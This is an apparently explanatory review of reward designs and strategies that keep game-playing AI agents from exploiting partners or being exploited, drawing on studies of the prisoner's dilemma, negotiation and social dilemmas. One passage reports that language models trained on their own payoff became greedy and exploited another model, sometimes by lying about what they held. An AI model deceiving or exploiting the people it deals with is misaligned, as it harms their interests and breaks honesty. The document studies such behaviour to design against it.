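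The best-known extension of inequity aversion to longer games charges repeatedly. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, dealt with games in which players earn rewards at different moments. They gave each player a fading score:

new score = decay × old score + latest reward.

The agent is penalized at every step for the gap between its own score and the others'. If scores decay by a factor of 0.9 per step, a single reward counts ten times in total. A weight of 0.04 would then deter a one-off defection that normally takes 0.4, if nothing else changed the gap. This may help explain why Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a weight of just 0.05 on being ahead and 5 on being behind. A designer can't reuse a weight in another formula without checking how often each formula applies the penalty.

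Hughes and colleagues argue for penalizing the agent early, because learning algorithms struggle to connect an action with harm that appears much later. An immediate penalty works as a warning. A shortfall penalty can also provide this warning if the designer bases it on the drop in the partner's expected payoff instead of waiting for the loss to occur. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, give another reason to use expected payoffs, since past rewards are an unreliable guide in games with a lot of chance.

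### A penalty is a price

An agent penalized for exploiting its partner will still do so when the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises from 5 to 10 in one unusual round. With a multiple of 2/3, defecting gives the agent 8 and cooperating gives 3. The designer would have needed to set the multiple to at least 7/3 before knowing that such a round would occur.

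A hard constraint forbids any policy that leaves the partner with a shortfall above a set limit. The agent maximises its own payoff among the remaining policies, and no gain justifies an exception. But if bad luck or a faulty model pushes the shortfall over the limit whatever the agent does, no permitted policy is left. The designer therefore needs a fallback, such as choosing the action with the smallest expected shortfall.

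A common way to train an agent under a constraint is to have the training algorithm raise the multiple when the average shortfall is above the limit and lower it when the average is below. If the limit is 0.3 points a round and the partner always cooperates, the multiple stays near 2/3. The agent then defects in about one round in ten, which brings the average shortfall up to the limit. An average can hide one partner's losses, so the designer may want a separate limit for each partner.

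### Weighted sums in training

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of its own reward an agent can keep before cooperation fails. Each agent keeps a fixed share and divides the rest equally among the others. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, each agent can keep at most 60%, which corresponds to the partner weight of 2/3.

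Larger games have no payoff table to calculate from, so Willis and colleagues first trained groups of seven agents, each on its own reward alone, and then lowered the share in steps. They used Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave some in the patch, and Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a river.

| Partner weight | Commons Harvest, group's total reward | Clean Up, group's total reward |
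|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

Agents cooperated only when the weight on their partner's payoff reached about 0.4 in Commons Harvest and 0.5 in Clean Up, and higher weights brought no further improvement. Each figure is an average of only five training runs, so the thresholds are approximate.

The total in Clean Up was higher, but not every agent picked apples. In one recorded run, an agent cleaned full time and picked none, though it still received a share of the other agents' rewards. A person who ended up cleaning would get nothing from a partner weight that existed only in the agents' training rewards, because no one would give them any apples.

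*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* tested a weighted sum in the same prisoner's dilemma. The agents scored each move by

(1 − *λ*) × agent's payoff + *λ* × partner's payoff,

which leads to the same preferences as a partner weight of *λ*/(1 − *λ*). The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 become 0.2 and 0.4. Pairs of agents with the same *λ* played 100 rounds. They both cooperated in 19.5% of rounds with *λ* at 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 82.9% at 0.5 and 99.1% at 0.7.

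Cooperation rose gradually because the agents chose partly at random and were more likely to make a mistake when the two moves had similar scores. Near-perfect cooperation required a partner weight of about 2.3, far above the theoretical minimum.

The experiments also showed that learning to predict a partner doesn't replace putting the partner's payoff in the reward. With *λ* at 0.4, agents that learned about their partner's habits both cooperated in 53% of rounds, compared with 28.5% for agents that didn't learn. With *λ* at zero, learning produced no mutual cooperation.

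Planning ahead can make up for a low weight if the partner reciprocates. An agent with *λ* at 0.3 played a partner that copied the agent's last move. The agent cooperated in 47% of rounds when it considered only the current round and in 94.7% when it planned two rounds ahead. Planning can't protect a partner who always cooperates, so the designer should set the weight high enough to protect that partner without it.

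A negative weight on the partner's payoff makes an agent spiteful, but in this game spiteful agents behaved almost exactly like selfish ones. Both defected nearly every time. A designer who wants to detect spite needs a game in which harming the partner also lowers the agent's own payoff.

### Aiming for a particular split

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide outcomes between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a range from competitive people, who want to come out ahead, to altruistic people, who want to maximise what others get.

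McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed this preference as an angle. The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it gets as much as the average of the others, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward is

agent's payoff − weight × distance between the target angle and the actual one.

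In the prisoner's dilemma, a 45° target works much like inequity aversion. Defecting against a cooperator misses the target by 45°, so the agent cooperates with a cooperator if the penalty for a miss of that size is at least 2 points. It still defects against a partner who defects.

A 90° target has the same flaw as the weighted sum. Cooperating with a defector meets this target exactly, so the agent does so as soon as the penalty for a 45° miss reaches 1 point. It stops exploiting cooperators only when that penalty reaches 2 points.

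McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five at a time, in games similar to Commons Harvest and Clean Up. They measured each group's total reward and how equally the agents shared it, with an equality score of 1 meaning that everyone received the same amount.

| Target angles in the population | Harvest game: total | Equality | Cleaning game: total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
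| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The all-altruist populations earned far more in total than the other uniform populations, but a few agents received most of the reward. Most agents gave, while a few specialised in taking. Populations with varied targets avoided this split and shared the reward much more equally. The 45° populations may have been at a disadvantage, because McKee and colleagues chose the weight on the angle by testing altruistic agents.

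Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five inequity-averse agents in similar games. A penalty on being ahead helped most in the cleaning game. In the harvest game, a penalty on being behind worked better, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for taking too much. In these games, a fine took 50 points from its target and 1 from the sender. Such fines can keep a group of agents in order, but few designers would want an agent to fine its human partner for being ahead.

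Wei and colleagues combined altruism and fairness in one formula:

reward = (*s* × agent's payoff^*ρ* + (1 − *s*) × partner's payoff^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

*s* is the share of weight on the agent's own payoff. When *ρ* = 1, the reward is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, and lower values of *ρ* favour equal payoffs. As *ρ* approaches 0, the reward approaches a product of the two payoffs, each raised to the power of its weight, so any outcome that leaves one party with nothing has a reward of zero in this limit. The agent then cooperates with a cooperator (a reward of 3 rather than 0) and defects on a defector (1 rather than 0) for every *s* between 0 and 1.

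In simulation, these agents earned more in total and split their earnings more equally than selfish and inequity-averse agents. But the formula is sensitive to where the payoff scale starts. If the designer adds 1 to every payoff and weights both players' payoffs equally, the agent's reward against a defector is about 2.45 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it cooperates.

### Penalising disappointment

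Guilt aversion comes closest to a shortfall penalty. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward:

reward = agent's payoff − *θ* × max(0, payoff the partner expected − partner's payoff).

The agent can't observe what payoff the partner expects, so it calculates this from its estimates of how likely the partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate.

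In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who is sure the agent will cooperate expects 3 points, and the agent needs a *θ* of at least 2/3 to cooperate, the same as under the shortfall penalty. If the cooperator thinks the agent is only 50% likely to cooperate, they expect 1.5 points and the threshold doubles to 4/3. If they expect the agent to defect, no value of *θ* makes it cooperate. An agent can therefore escape the penalty by treating its partner badly until they stop expecting better.

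The formula also helps people who expect too much. A defector who is sure the agent will cooperate expects 5 points, so the agent cooperates once *θ* reaches 1/4. Basing the comparison payoff on the partner's own behavior avoids both problems.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation is easier. In one version, two hunters get 40 points each if they hunt a stag together and 20 each if they both trap hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 30. Neither player gains by abandoning a joint stag hunt, so cooperation depends on each trusting the other to hunt the stag.

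They set *θ* at 200, so an agent hunts the stag even if it knows its partner is trapping hares, as long as it estimates that the partner expects more than 20.1 points. The agent gives up 20 points and its partner gains 10. When two such agents play each other, this weight pushes both towards hunting the stag. With a person who kept trapping hares, the agent would lose 20 points every time.

In a version played on a small grid, selfish learners failed to cooperate wherever they started. When the agents started near the stag, guilt-averse and inequity-averse agents did about equally well. When they started near the hares, the guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster than the inequity-averse ones. Guilt-averse agents learned more slowly if they didn't update their estimate of what the partner believed about them, because they misjudged what the partner expected.

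### A selfish agent can serve both sides

Most of the evidence above comes from agents playing each other. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* also tested its rewards with people, in a negotiation over books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items and could score up to 10 points, but both got nothing if they failed to agree. The fair agents trained with inequity aversion, with both weights at 0.75, and the selfish agents trained on their own points. One agent of each kind learned by negotiating with a model that imitated people, one with a fair agent and one with a selfish agent. Each of these six agents then held about 100 conversations with people.

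| Agent's reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation of people | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitation of people | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7% |

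People averaged 5.73 points with fair agents and 5.16 with selfish ones, a statistically reliable difference. The agents' own scores didn't differ reliably. When a deal was reached, selfish agents got 6.79 points and fair ones 6.28, but fair agents made up the difference by losing fewer deals.

The selfish agent that trained with a stubborn partner did clearly better for people than the other selfish agents did. It also did as well for them as the fair agents, with a lead small enough to be chance. This seems to be because its training partner often refused to give way, and talks that reached 20 turns counted as failures. The agent had to make concessions to score anything, so it learned to give up items it valued less. In one conversation, the person valued only the book, at 10 points. The agent took the ball and two hats for 7 points and left the book to the person.

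The fair reward would have discouraged that deal. The agent was 3 points behind, so its reward would have been 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, less than the 5 it would get from a deal worth 5 points to each side. The 7–10 deal is better for both sides but scores lower because their payoffs are further apart. A weighted sum with any positive partner weight would favour the 7–10 deal, as would a shortfall penalty with a comparison payoff of no more than 5. This problem may partly explain why deals with fair agents were worth 12.0 to 12.7 points in total, compared with 13.4 for the selfish agent that trained with a selfish partner.

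People were more satisfied with the fair agents than the selfish ones and liked them more. Among the selfish agents, the one trained with a selfish partner got the best ratings, close to the fair agents' ratings. All participants were American native English speakers who negotiated once, so the results may not apply to repeated negotiations or other cultures.

The study is good evidence that self-interest can lead an agent to treat its partners decently when they are able to refuse, but it doesn't show that a selfish reward protects people who rarely refuse. About 80% of the conversations the imitation model learned from ended in agreement, and the model accepted bad deals. An agent trained with it learned to make demands that real people turned down.

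### If the partner's payoff is wrong

In most of the simulations, the agents knew exactly what their partners received. A designer usually has to estimate what a human partner receives, and an error in that estimate changes the weight needed to stop exploitation. The table shows the minimum weights needed for an agent to cooperate with a cooperator in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with no weight on being behind.

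| Error in the partner's recorded payoff | Weighted sum, *w* | Inequity aversion, *b* | Shortfall penalty, *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 points too high in every outcome | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2, or 0.67 if the comparison payoff has the same error |
| Half its true size | 1.33 | 0.57 | 1.33 |

A constant error in measuring the partner's payoff doesn't change which option has the higher weighted sum, because it adds the same amount to both. It does affect inequity aversion. With an error of 2 points, a cooperator left with nothing would be counted as having 2. For a shortfall penalty, the designer can cancel such errors by using the same measure for the actual and comparison payoffs.

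No weight can correct a measure of the partner's payoff that ranks outcomes wrongly. The negotiation over the single book also included three hats and a ball, all worthless to the person. A designer who counted items instead of adding up their values would reward the agent for taking the book and leaving the person the other four items, which are worth no points.

If the ranking is right but the size of the partner's loss is uncertain, the designer can add a margin. A shortfall multiple of 2 still stops exploitation if the record shows only a third of the partner's true loss. But it also makes the agent cooperate with more people who are likely to defect. When the record is accurate, the agent will cooperate with a partner who has as little as a one-in-five chance of cooperating. With such a partner, the agent averages 0.6 points a round by cooperating, compared with 1.8 by defecting.

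## Keep the agent from being exploited in turn

A rule that protects the partner regardless of what they do also protects a partner who defects. If an agent always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, a person can defect ten times and collect 50 points while the agent gets nothing. Requiring cooperation only while the partner is below a threshold limits the agent's loss but doesn't prevent it. The agent usually acts for an employer, a customer or an owner, so a person bears that loss too.

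### People take more from machines

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game once and knew whether their partner was a human or an AI agent. The agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can give both players 70, or keep 100 and leave the first with nothing. When the first player was human, 75% of second players chose the even split, compared with only 34% when it was an AI agent. Distrust can't explain the gap, because the second players already knew that their partner had cooperated.

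| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from AI as from humans in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of those who expected a human partner to cooperate also cooperated, compared with 54% of those who expected an AI partner to cooperate. Stag Hunt tested whether people simply wanted to beat the machine, because defecting on a cooperator in that game puts a player ahead of their partner but earns them fewer points than cooperating would. The small difference between humans and AI in that game could be due to chance.

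Four more experiments changed the description of the agent. Some participants learned that its earnings would go to an institution, and others learned nothing about how it reasoned. People still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, they cooperated more than before, perhaps partly because they had become more cautious during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The last experiment used a new game in which one player takes a risk purely for the other's benefit. The other player can then share four stars equally or keep them all. 43% shared with a human partner and 22% with an AI partner, though only about 50 people in each group reached this decision. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI agent.

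In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American data. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41% and 42%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one it observed across both games, so people in Japan may still exploit machines a little. The gap between the countries was statistically reliable in the Trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

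People who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5. Guilt may restrain people in Japan, but these data show only that guilt and restraint are correlated.

An agent that always trusts the second player would average about 39 points with the Japanese participants and 24 with the Americans, compared with 30 for stopping at once. But in most of these games, nobody received the agent's points. Other research that Karpus and colleagues cite found that people share more with a computer when its payoff goes to another person, so telling people whom the agent works for might make them less likely to exploit it.

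### Cooperate without rewarding defection

The usual remedy is conditional cooperation, in which the agent cooperates only as long as its partner does. The simplest version is to copy the partner's last move, and another is consequentialist conditional cooperation.

In *Partners or rivals?* (2015), Christian Hilbe, Arne Traulsen and Karl Sigmund distinguished partner strategies from rival strategies. A player with a partner strategy keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation. Opponents can average at most 3 points a round against this player, and they can reach 3 only if the player does too. A player with a rival strategy never earns less than the opponent. Extortion and always defecting are both rival strategies.

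A partner strategy can forgive some defections, up to a limit. Suppose the agent always returns cooperation and also cooperates after a share *f* of defections. A person who defects once gains 2 points. If the agent defects in the next round while the person cooperates, the person gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3 × (1 − *f*), which is more than the gain as long as *f* is below 1/3. Someone who always defects averages 1 + 4*f* points a round, so forgiving a quarter of defections limits them to an average of 2.

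Some strategies that restore cooperation still let a person exploit the agent. "Win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move after getting 3 or 5 points and changes it after getting 0 or 1. A person who always defects against it alternates between getting 5 points and 1 point. They average 3 points a round, the same as they would get from mutual cooperation, while the agent averages half a point.

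There is some evidence that partner strategies work with people. The strongly generous program that played against the German students used one, and it scored less than its opponents but more than either extortionate program. So a designer who wants the agent to do well has to accept that its partner may do slightly better.

### Learning when to stop cooperating

Outside simple games, an agent has no ready-made moves called "cooperate" and "defect", and it often can't see what its partner receives. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained an agent that observes only its own rewards. It learns to estimate the total future reward that each pair of moves will bring it. A second model predicts how the partner will respond to each move the agent might make. The agent then swaps the roles and uses its own estimates to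 judge what the partner would get:

cooperative score = agent's value + *α* × agent's value with the roles swapped.

The agent learns a cooperative policy from this score and a defecting policy from a version that subtracts the swapped value instead of adding it.

On its own, the cooperative policy can be exploited in the same way as a weighted sum. In the prisoner's dilemma that Morri and colleagues used, defecting on a cooperator earns 4 points instead of the usual 5. If only the current round counts, any *α* above 1/3 makes the agent cooperate with cooperators and defectors alike. They tested the policy against a learner trained to maximize its own payoff with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent averaged 0.7 points a round and the learner averaged 3.7.

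The remedy is a running tally of disappointments:

new tally = max(0, old tally + value expected from a cooperative partner − value of the partner's actual move).

When the tally passes a threshold, the agent follows its defecting policy for a fixed number of rounds. It then resets the tally to zero and cooperates again.

If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the agent expects a cooperative partner to cooperate 95% of the time, each defection adds 2.85 to the tally and each cooperative move subtracts 0.15, counting only the current round. It therefore takes 19 cooperative rounds to cancel one defection. With a threshold of 4, the agent ignores a single defection but punishes the partner if another follows within 12 rounds. A person who knew this could defect once every 20 rounds without being punished, and the agent would lose an average of 0.15 points a round.

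With the switching rule, the agent and the PPO learner together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6 points a round, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. The result was the same whether the agent learned its policies beforehand or during the game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, the pair did better when the agent learned its policies beforehand. They earned 19.3 out of 20 that way and 16.8 when it learned them during play, compared with 14 for two PPO learners.

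Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small version of the river-cleaning game where an agent can also "zap" its partner out of play for five rounds. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, twice as many as the agent that always followed its cooperative policy. Its PPO partner cleaned more, but the pair's total reward was 16, compared with 18 for the always-cooperative agent and its partner. Results varied so much between runs that this difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that punishment helped the agents divide the work.

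Swapping roles also assumes that the partner wants roughly what the agent would want in their place. The method worked when the players ranked the outcomes the same way, even though their payoffs differed in size. A person may rank the outcomes differently from the agent. Morri and colleagues tested the method only with other learning algorithms as partners.

Language models pose a slightly different problem, because they start out with cooperative habits learned from human text. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning removes these habits. Every open model they trained on its own payoff became greedy in all three games. One also learned to exploit OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, sometimes by lying about what it held.

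They then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage for a player is how much better it serves that player than expected. In simplified form, the training signal is

agent's advantage + *β* × agent's past advantages × partner's advantage.

The extra term reinforces actions that help the partner if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the partner if it has gone badly. The Reciprocator's bonus has much the same effect. During training, each model played half its games against earlier versions of itself to vary its partners.

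In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained with Advantage Alignment learned to copy their partner's last move, so they cooperated with cooperators and lost only the first round to partners who always defected. In a harder game, two players divided ten coins. Each coin was worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and neither could tell which without exchanging messages. Models trained on the sum of both payoffs did as well as possible with each other, but greedy models took everything from them. The Advantage Alignment models cooperated with the cooperative models and almost always refused to give way to the greedy ones.

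Piche and colleagues also trained new models specifically to beat the Advantage Alignment models, but the new models learned to cooperate instead. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a test against fixed opponents. But the test included only the six of eight training runs that had reached high payoffs, so a designer can't count on every run producing a model this robust.

### What one slip can start

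In another of Piche and colleagues' games, where players divided items without exchanging messages, the models learned a strategy close to "grim trigger". After a single defection by their partner, they could defect for the rest of the game. This deters deliberate defection, but it could also punish people who press the wrong button, misread an offer or miss a deadline.

Suppose a person means to cooperate but defects by mistake in round 3 of ten, and otherwise copies the agent's last move. A grim-trigger agent treats the mistake as deliberate and defects from round 4 onwards. The person, who cooperated in round 4 and got nothing, starts defecting in round 5. Both defect for the last six rounds and finish with 17 points each. If the agent had ignored the mistake, it would have finished with 27 points and the person with 32.

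The table compares four responses, and also shows how each would do against someone who defects on purpose in every round.

| Agent's response to defection | Person slips once: agent, person | Person always defects: agent, person |
|---|---|---|
| Defects for good | 17, 17 | 9, 14 |
| Copies the last move | 26, 26 | 9, 14 |
| Copies, but forgives a quarter of defections | 25.9, 29.3 | 6.75, 23 |
| Ignores one defection, defects for three rounds after another, then starts afresh | 27, 32 | 6, 26 |

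After one mistake, an agent that exactly copies its partner's moves avoids mutual defection, but the two sides take turns defecting until the game ends. A second mistake could leave both defecting. A more forgiving agent ends the cycle sooner but gives more points to a deliberate defector. Even against the most tolerant agent in the table, that defector earns only 26 points, less than the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

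How much the agent should forgive depends on how often defections are mistakes. In many applications, the agent could also ask the person what they meant before responding, which does far less harm than six rounds of mutual defection.

### Is punishment a harm?

An agent that defects on a person lowers that person's payoff, so a critic could reasonably object that a rule meant to prevent harm shouldn't allow it. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, whether this is harm depends on the default behavior the agent is compared with. Someone who defects ten times against an agent that copies their previous move gets 14 points. They would have gotten 50 from an agent that always cooperates, so if that is the default, the harm is 36 points. But that default entitles people to whatever they can take from the agent. If the default is copying, there is no harm, and the person can restore cooperation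 at any time by cooperating once.

The objection is much stronger when punishment follows a mistake. The person who made one mistake was 15 points worse off with the grim-trigger agent than with the tolerant one, and did nothing to deserve that. The objection is also strong when the person doesn't know what the agent is responding to or will never meet it again. Punishment can't teach them anything in those cases, so it has to be justified by what it saves the agent.

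Not all responses do the same damage. An agent can refuse further gains, withdraw or retaliate.

An agent can refuse an exploitative partner further gains by no longer cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a defector gives the agent 1 point instead of 0 and the partner 1 instead of 5. The agent can also withdraw, leaving each side with whatever it can get elsewhere. Withdrawing is better for both than mutual defection if each can get 2 points a round elsewhere, but worse if each gets less than 1. It also removes the chance to recover from a misunderstanding, and it may be a heavy penalty for a person who depends on the agent.

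Retaliating means acting to lower the partner's payoff, even if the agent's own payoff also falls. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects is both refusing to cooperate and retaliating. In CleanUp-Lite the two are separate, since an agent could refuse by no longer cleaning the river or retaliate by zapping its partner. The defecting policy in Reciprocal Q-Augmentation learns to lower the partner's payoff, so it retaliates where the game allows. A designer could set that policy's weight on the partner's payoff to zero, so that the agent pursues only its own payoff.

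When a human partner exploits the agent, the best first response is to refuse the person further gains. This stops most of the loss, and the person can reverse it with a single cooperative move. Withdrawal makes sense if the person keeps defecting and both sides have alternatives. Retaliation is hard to justify when the agent can protect itself without it.

### Would people choose an agent that never exploits?

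An agent that treats partners fairly has no effect unless someone uses it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a large population in which people choose an AI agent to act for them. They can choose a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which does whatever its user prefers.

The model pairs people at random for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Some are selfish and care only about their own payoff. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation. Before acting, each person sees which AI the other chose, but not the other's type. Over time, the type that earns more points becomes more common.

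Ao and Wu illustrate the model with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extra benefit of 3. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to conditional cooperators, more than the 5 they would get by defecting against a cooperator. Without moral AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. Below that level, they are too likely to meet a selfish person, so everyone defects.

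Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Everyone gets 1 point without moral AI. When it is available, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it, because other conditional cooperators will cooperate once they see that the AI can't defect. No selfish person adopts it. Conditional cooperators then average 1.31 points, and selfish people average 2.12 because they can defect on every moral AI they meet. Both groups are better off, but the selfish group gains more and grows.

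Using moral AI makes conditional cooperators rarer, which leads fewer people to use it. Once their share of the population falls from 40% to about 17%, nobody uses moral AI and everyone defects again.

Small imperfections change when people stop using moral AI. If people can see each other's AI only 80% of the time, moral AI is less useful as a promise to cooperate, and people stop using it once the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 21%. If moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, it becomes more attractive, so people use it for longer and the share falls further.

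A right to refuse can stop the decline. If people can turn down a match after seeing the other person's AI, there is an equilibrium in which everybody uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use it too, since otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone gets 3 points, so neither type gains on the other. But other equilibria still favour selfish people, and the model can't predict which one a real population would reach.

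These results are a warning about agents that can never defect. An agent can avoid exploiting people and still protect itself, but the model doesn't include one. Agents that cooperated only with others under the same constraint, and defected against unconstrained ones, would get 3 points with each other and at least 1 with anyone else. Their users would therefore never do worse than under mutual defection. The model also assumes that people's values follow their earnings and that choosing an AI costs nothing. It leaves out laws, reputations and repeated dealings, any of which could make fair agents more attractive.

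Other research finds unconditional cooperators more useful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a small share of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation in a population. It also cites an experiment in which people who always cooperated stabilised cooperation among more selfish players in repeated games. In the models, the benefit depends on how strongly people imitate whoever earns the most. The designer also sets the number of cooperative agents, so they don't disappear when they earn less than others. A public body could pay to keep such agents running, but a company whose customers can switch to a less scrupulous agent probably couldn't.

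## Test the rule against simulated partners

An agent that treats its training partners well may treat others badly. The selfish negotiators that learned from a compliant imitation of people made demands that real people turned down. Designers therefore need to test a trained agent with partners it hasn't met. Simulated partners let them do this thousands of times before the agent can hurt anyone.

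In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer wanted an agent that cooperates with pure cooperators, avoids exploitation by pure defectors and gives everyone else a reason to cooperate. Testing for all three behaviors takes at least three kinds of simulated partner. Real people also learn and make mistakes, so the designer needs simulated partners that do the same.

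| Simulated partner | Fault it can reveal in the agent |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Exploits people who never retaliate |
| Always defects | Lets others exploit it |
| Copies the agent's last move | Starts or prolongs a run of defections |
| Learns from one game to the next | Trains partners to accept less, or teaches them that defecting pays |
| Imitates people, with occasional slips | Punishes honest mistakes |

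The designer pairs the agent with each simulated partner and records what both receive. The designer then pairs the same partner with a reference agent, such as one that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Comparing the two pairings shows how much less the partner receives with the tested agent than with the reference agent, and how much more the tested agent receives than the reference agent does.

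A partner that acts partly at random should get the same random draws in both pairings. Suppose a partner tosses a coin every round to decide whether to cooperate, and the designer compares an agent that always defects with a reference agent that always cooperates. With the same tosses in both pairings, the partner scores 3 points less against the defector in rounds where it cooperates and 4 points less in rounds where it defects, so the measured loss varies by only 1 point. Fresh tosses for each pairing would add enough variation that the designer would need five times as many games to estimate the average loss equally precisely.

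Simulated partners that learn need to play a series of games, so that any shaping has time to show. The test partners also shouldn't come from the model that the agent's rule uses to estimate the comparison payoff. If they do, the rule's predictions will fit them perfectly, and the test can't show whether the predictions fit people.

### Ten rounds with three partners

Here are the cumulative payoffs of four agents in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The last agent follows the reversed form of conditional cooperation, with a threshold of 2.7 points a round.

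| Agent | With a cooperator: agent, partner | With a defector: agent, partner | With a copier: agent, partner | Average: agent, partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 50, 0 | 10, 10 | 14, 9 | 24.7, 6.3 |
| Always cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 50 | 30, 30 | 20, 36.7 |
| Cooperates first, then copies | 30, 30 | 9, 14 | 30, 30 | 23, 24.7 |
| Keeps its partner at 2.7 a round | 30, 30 | 6, 26 | 30, 30 | 22, 28.7 |

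If the designer ranks the agents by their partners' average payoff, the unconditional cooperator comes first and the copying agent third. But every agent except the one that always defects treats cooperators and copiers identically, so these agents' averages differ only because of how much they give to defectors. Ranking by the two sides' combined payoff doesn't help, because the unconditional cooperator still comes first.

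Ranking agents by their own payoff puts the constant defector first with this mix of partners, but the ranking depends on the mix. If half the partners were copiers and the rest were evenly split between cooperators and defectors, the constant defector would average 22 points and the copying agent 24.75. A designer should therefore report results for each type of partner and set a separate standard for each. A cooperating partner should end with about 30 points. With a defecting partner, the agent should end close to the 10 points it could have secured by defecting throughout.

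When the partner is a defector, mutual defection is a better baseline than the copying agent. The constant defector leaves another defector with 10 points, 4 fewer than the copying agent would, and earns 1 point more itself. The definition counts this as exploitation, even though the partner would get the 4 extra points only because the copying agent opens by cooperating, and a defector has no obvious claim to that cooperation.

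Testing with only these three simple partners also misses some faults. An agent that defects for good after a single defection would get the same results in this table as the copying agent. Testing with a partner that defects once by mistake and otherwise copies the agent would show the difference between the two.

### What a joint score leaves out

*Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) defines cooperation by comparing the actual outcome with the one a self-interested agent would have brought about in similar circumstances, given how the others behave. To find the self-interested outcome, the designer treats the other parties' behaviour as part of the environment, which turns a game with several parties into an ordinary planning problem with a single decision-maker. Barnett and colleagues applied the measure to several mixed-motive games and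 to predator-prey simulations.

Suppose an agent cooperates in all ten rounds of two games, one with a steady cooperator and one with a copier. The joint score is 60 in both games. A self-interested agent would have defected on the cooperator in every round and left it with nothing, so the agent's restraint gave that partner 30 points. A self-interested agent that knew when the game would end would have cooperated with the copier for nine rounds and defected in the last. The copier would still have scored 27 points, so the agent's restraint gave it only 3 more.

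The measure also depends on how far ahead the self-interested agent looks. If it considered only the current round, it would defect on the copier every time and leave the copier with 9 points, so the tested agent's restraint would be worth 21 points by comparison. Barnett and colleagues therefore require the user to specify the horizon.

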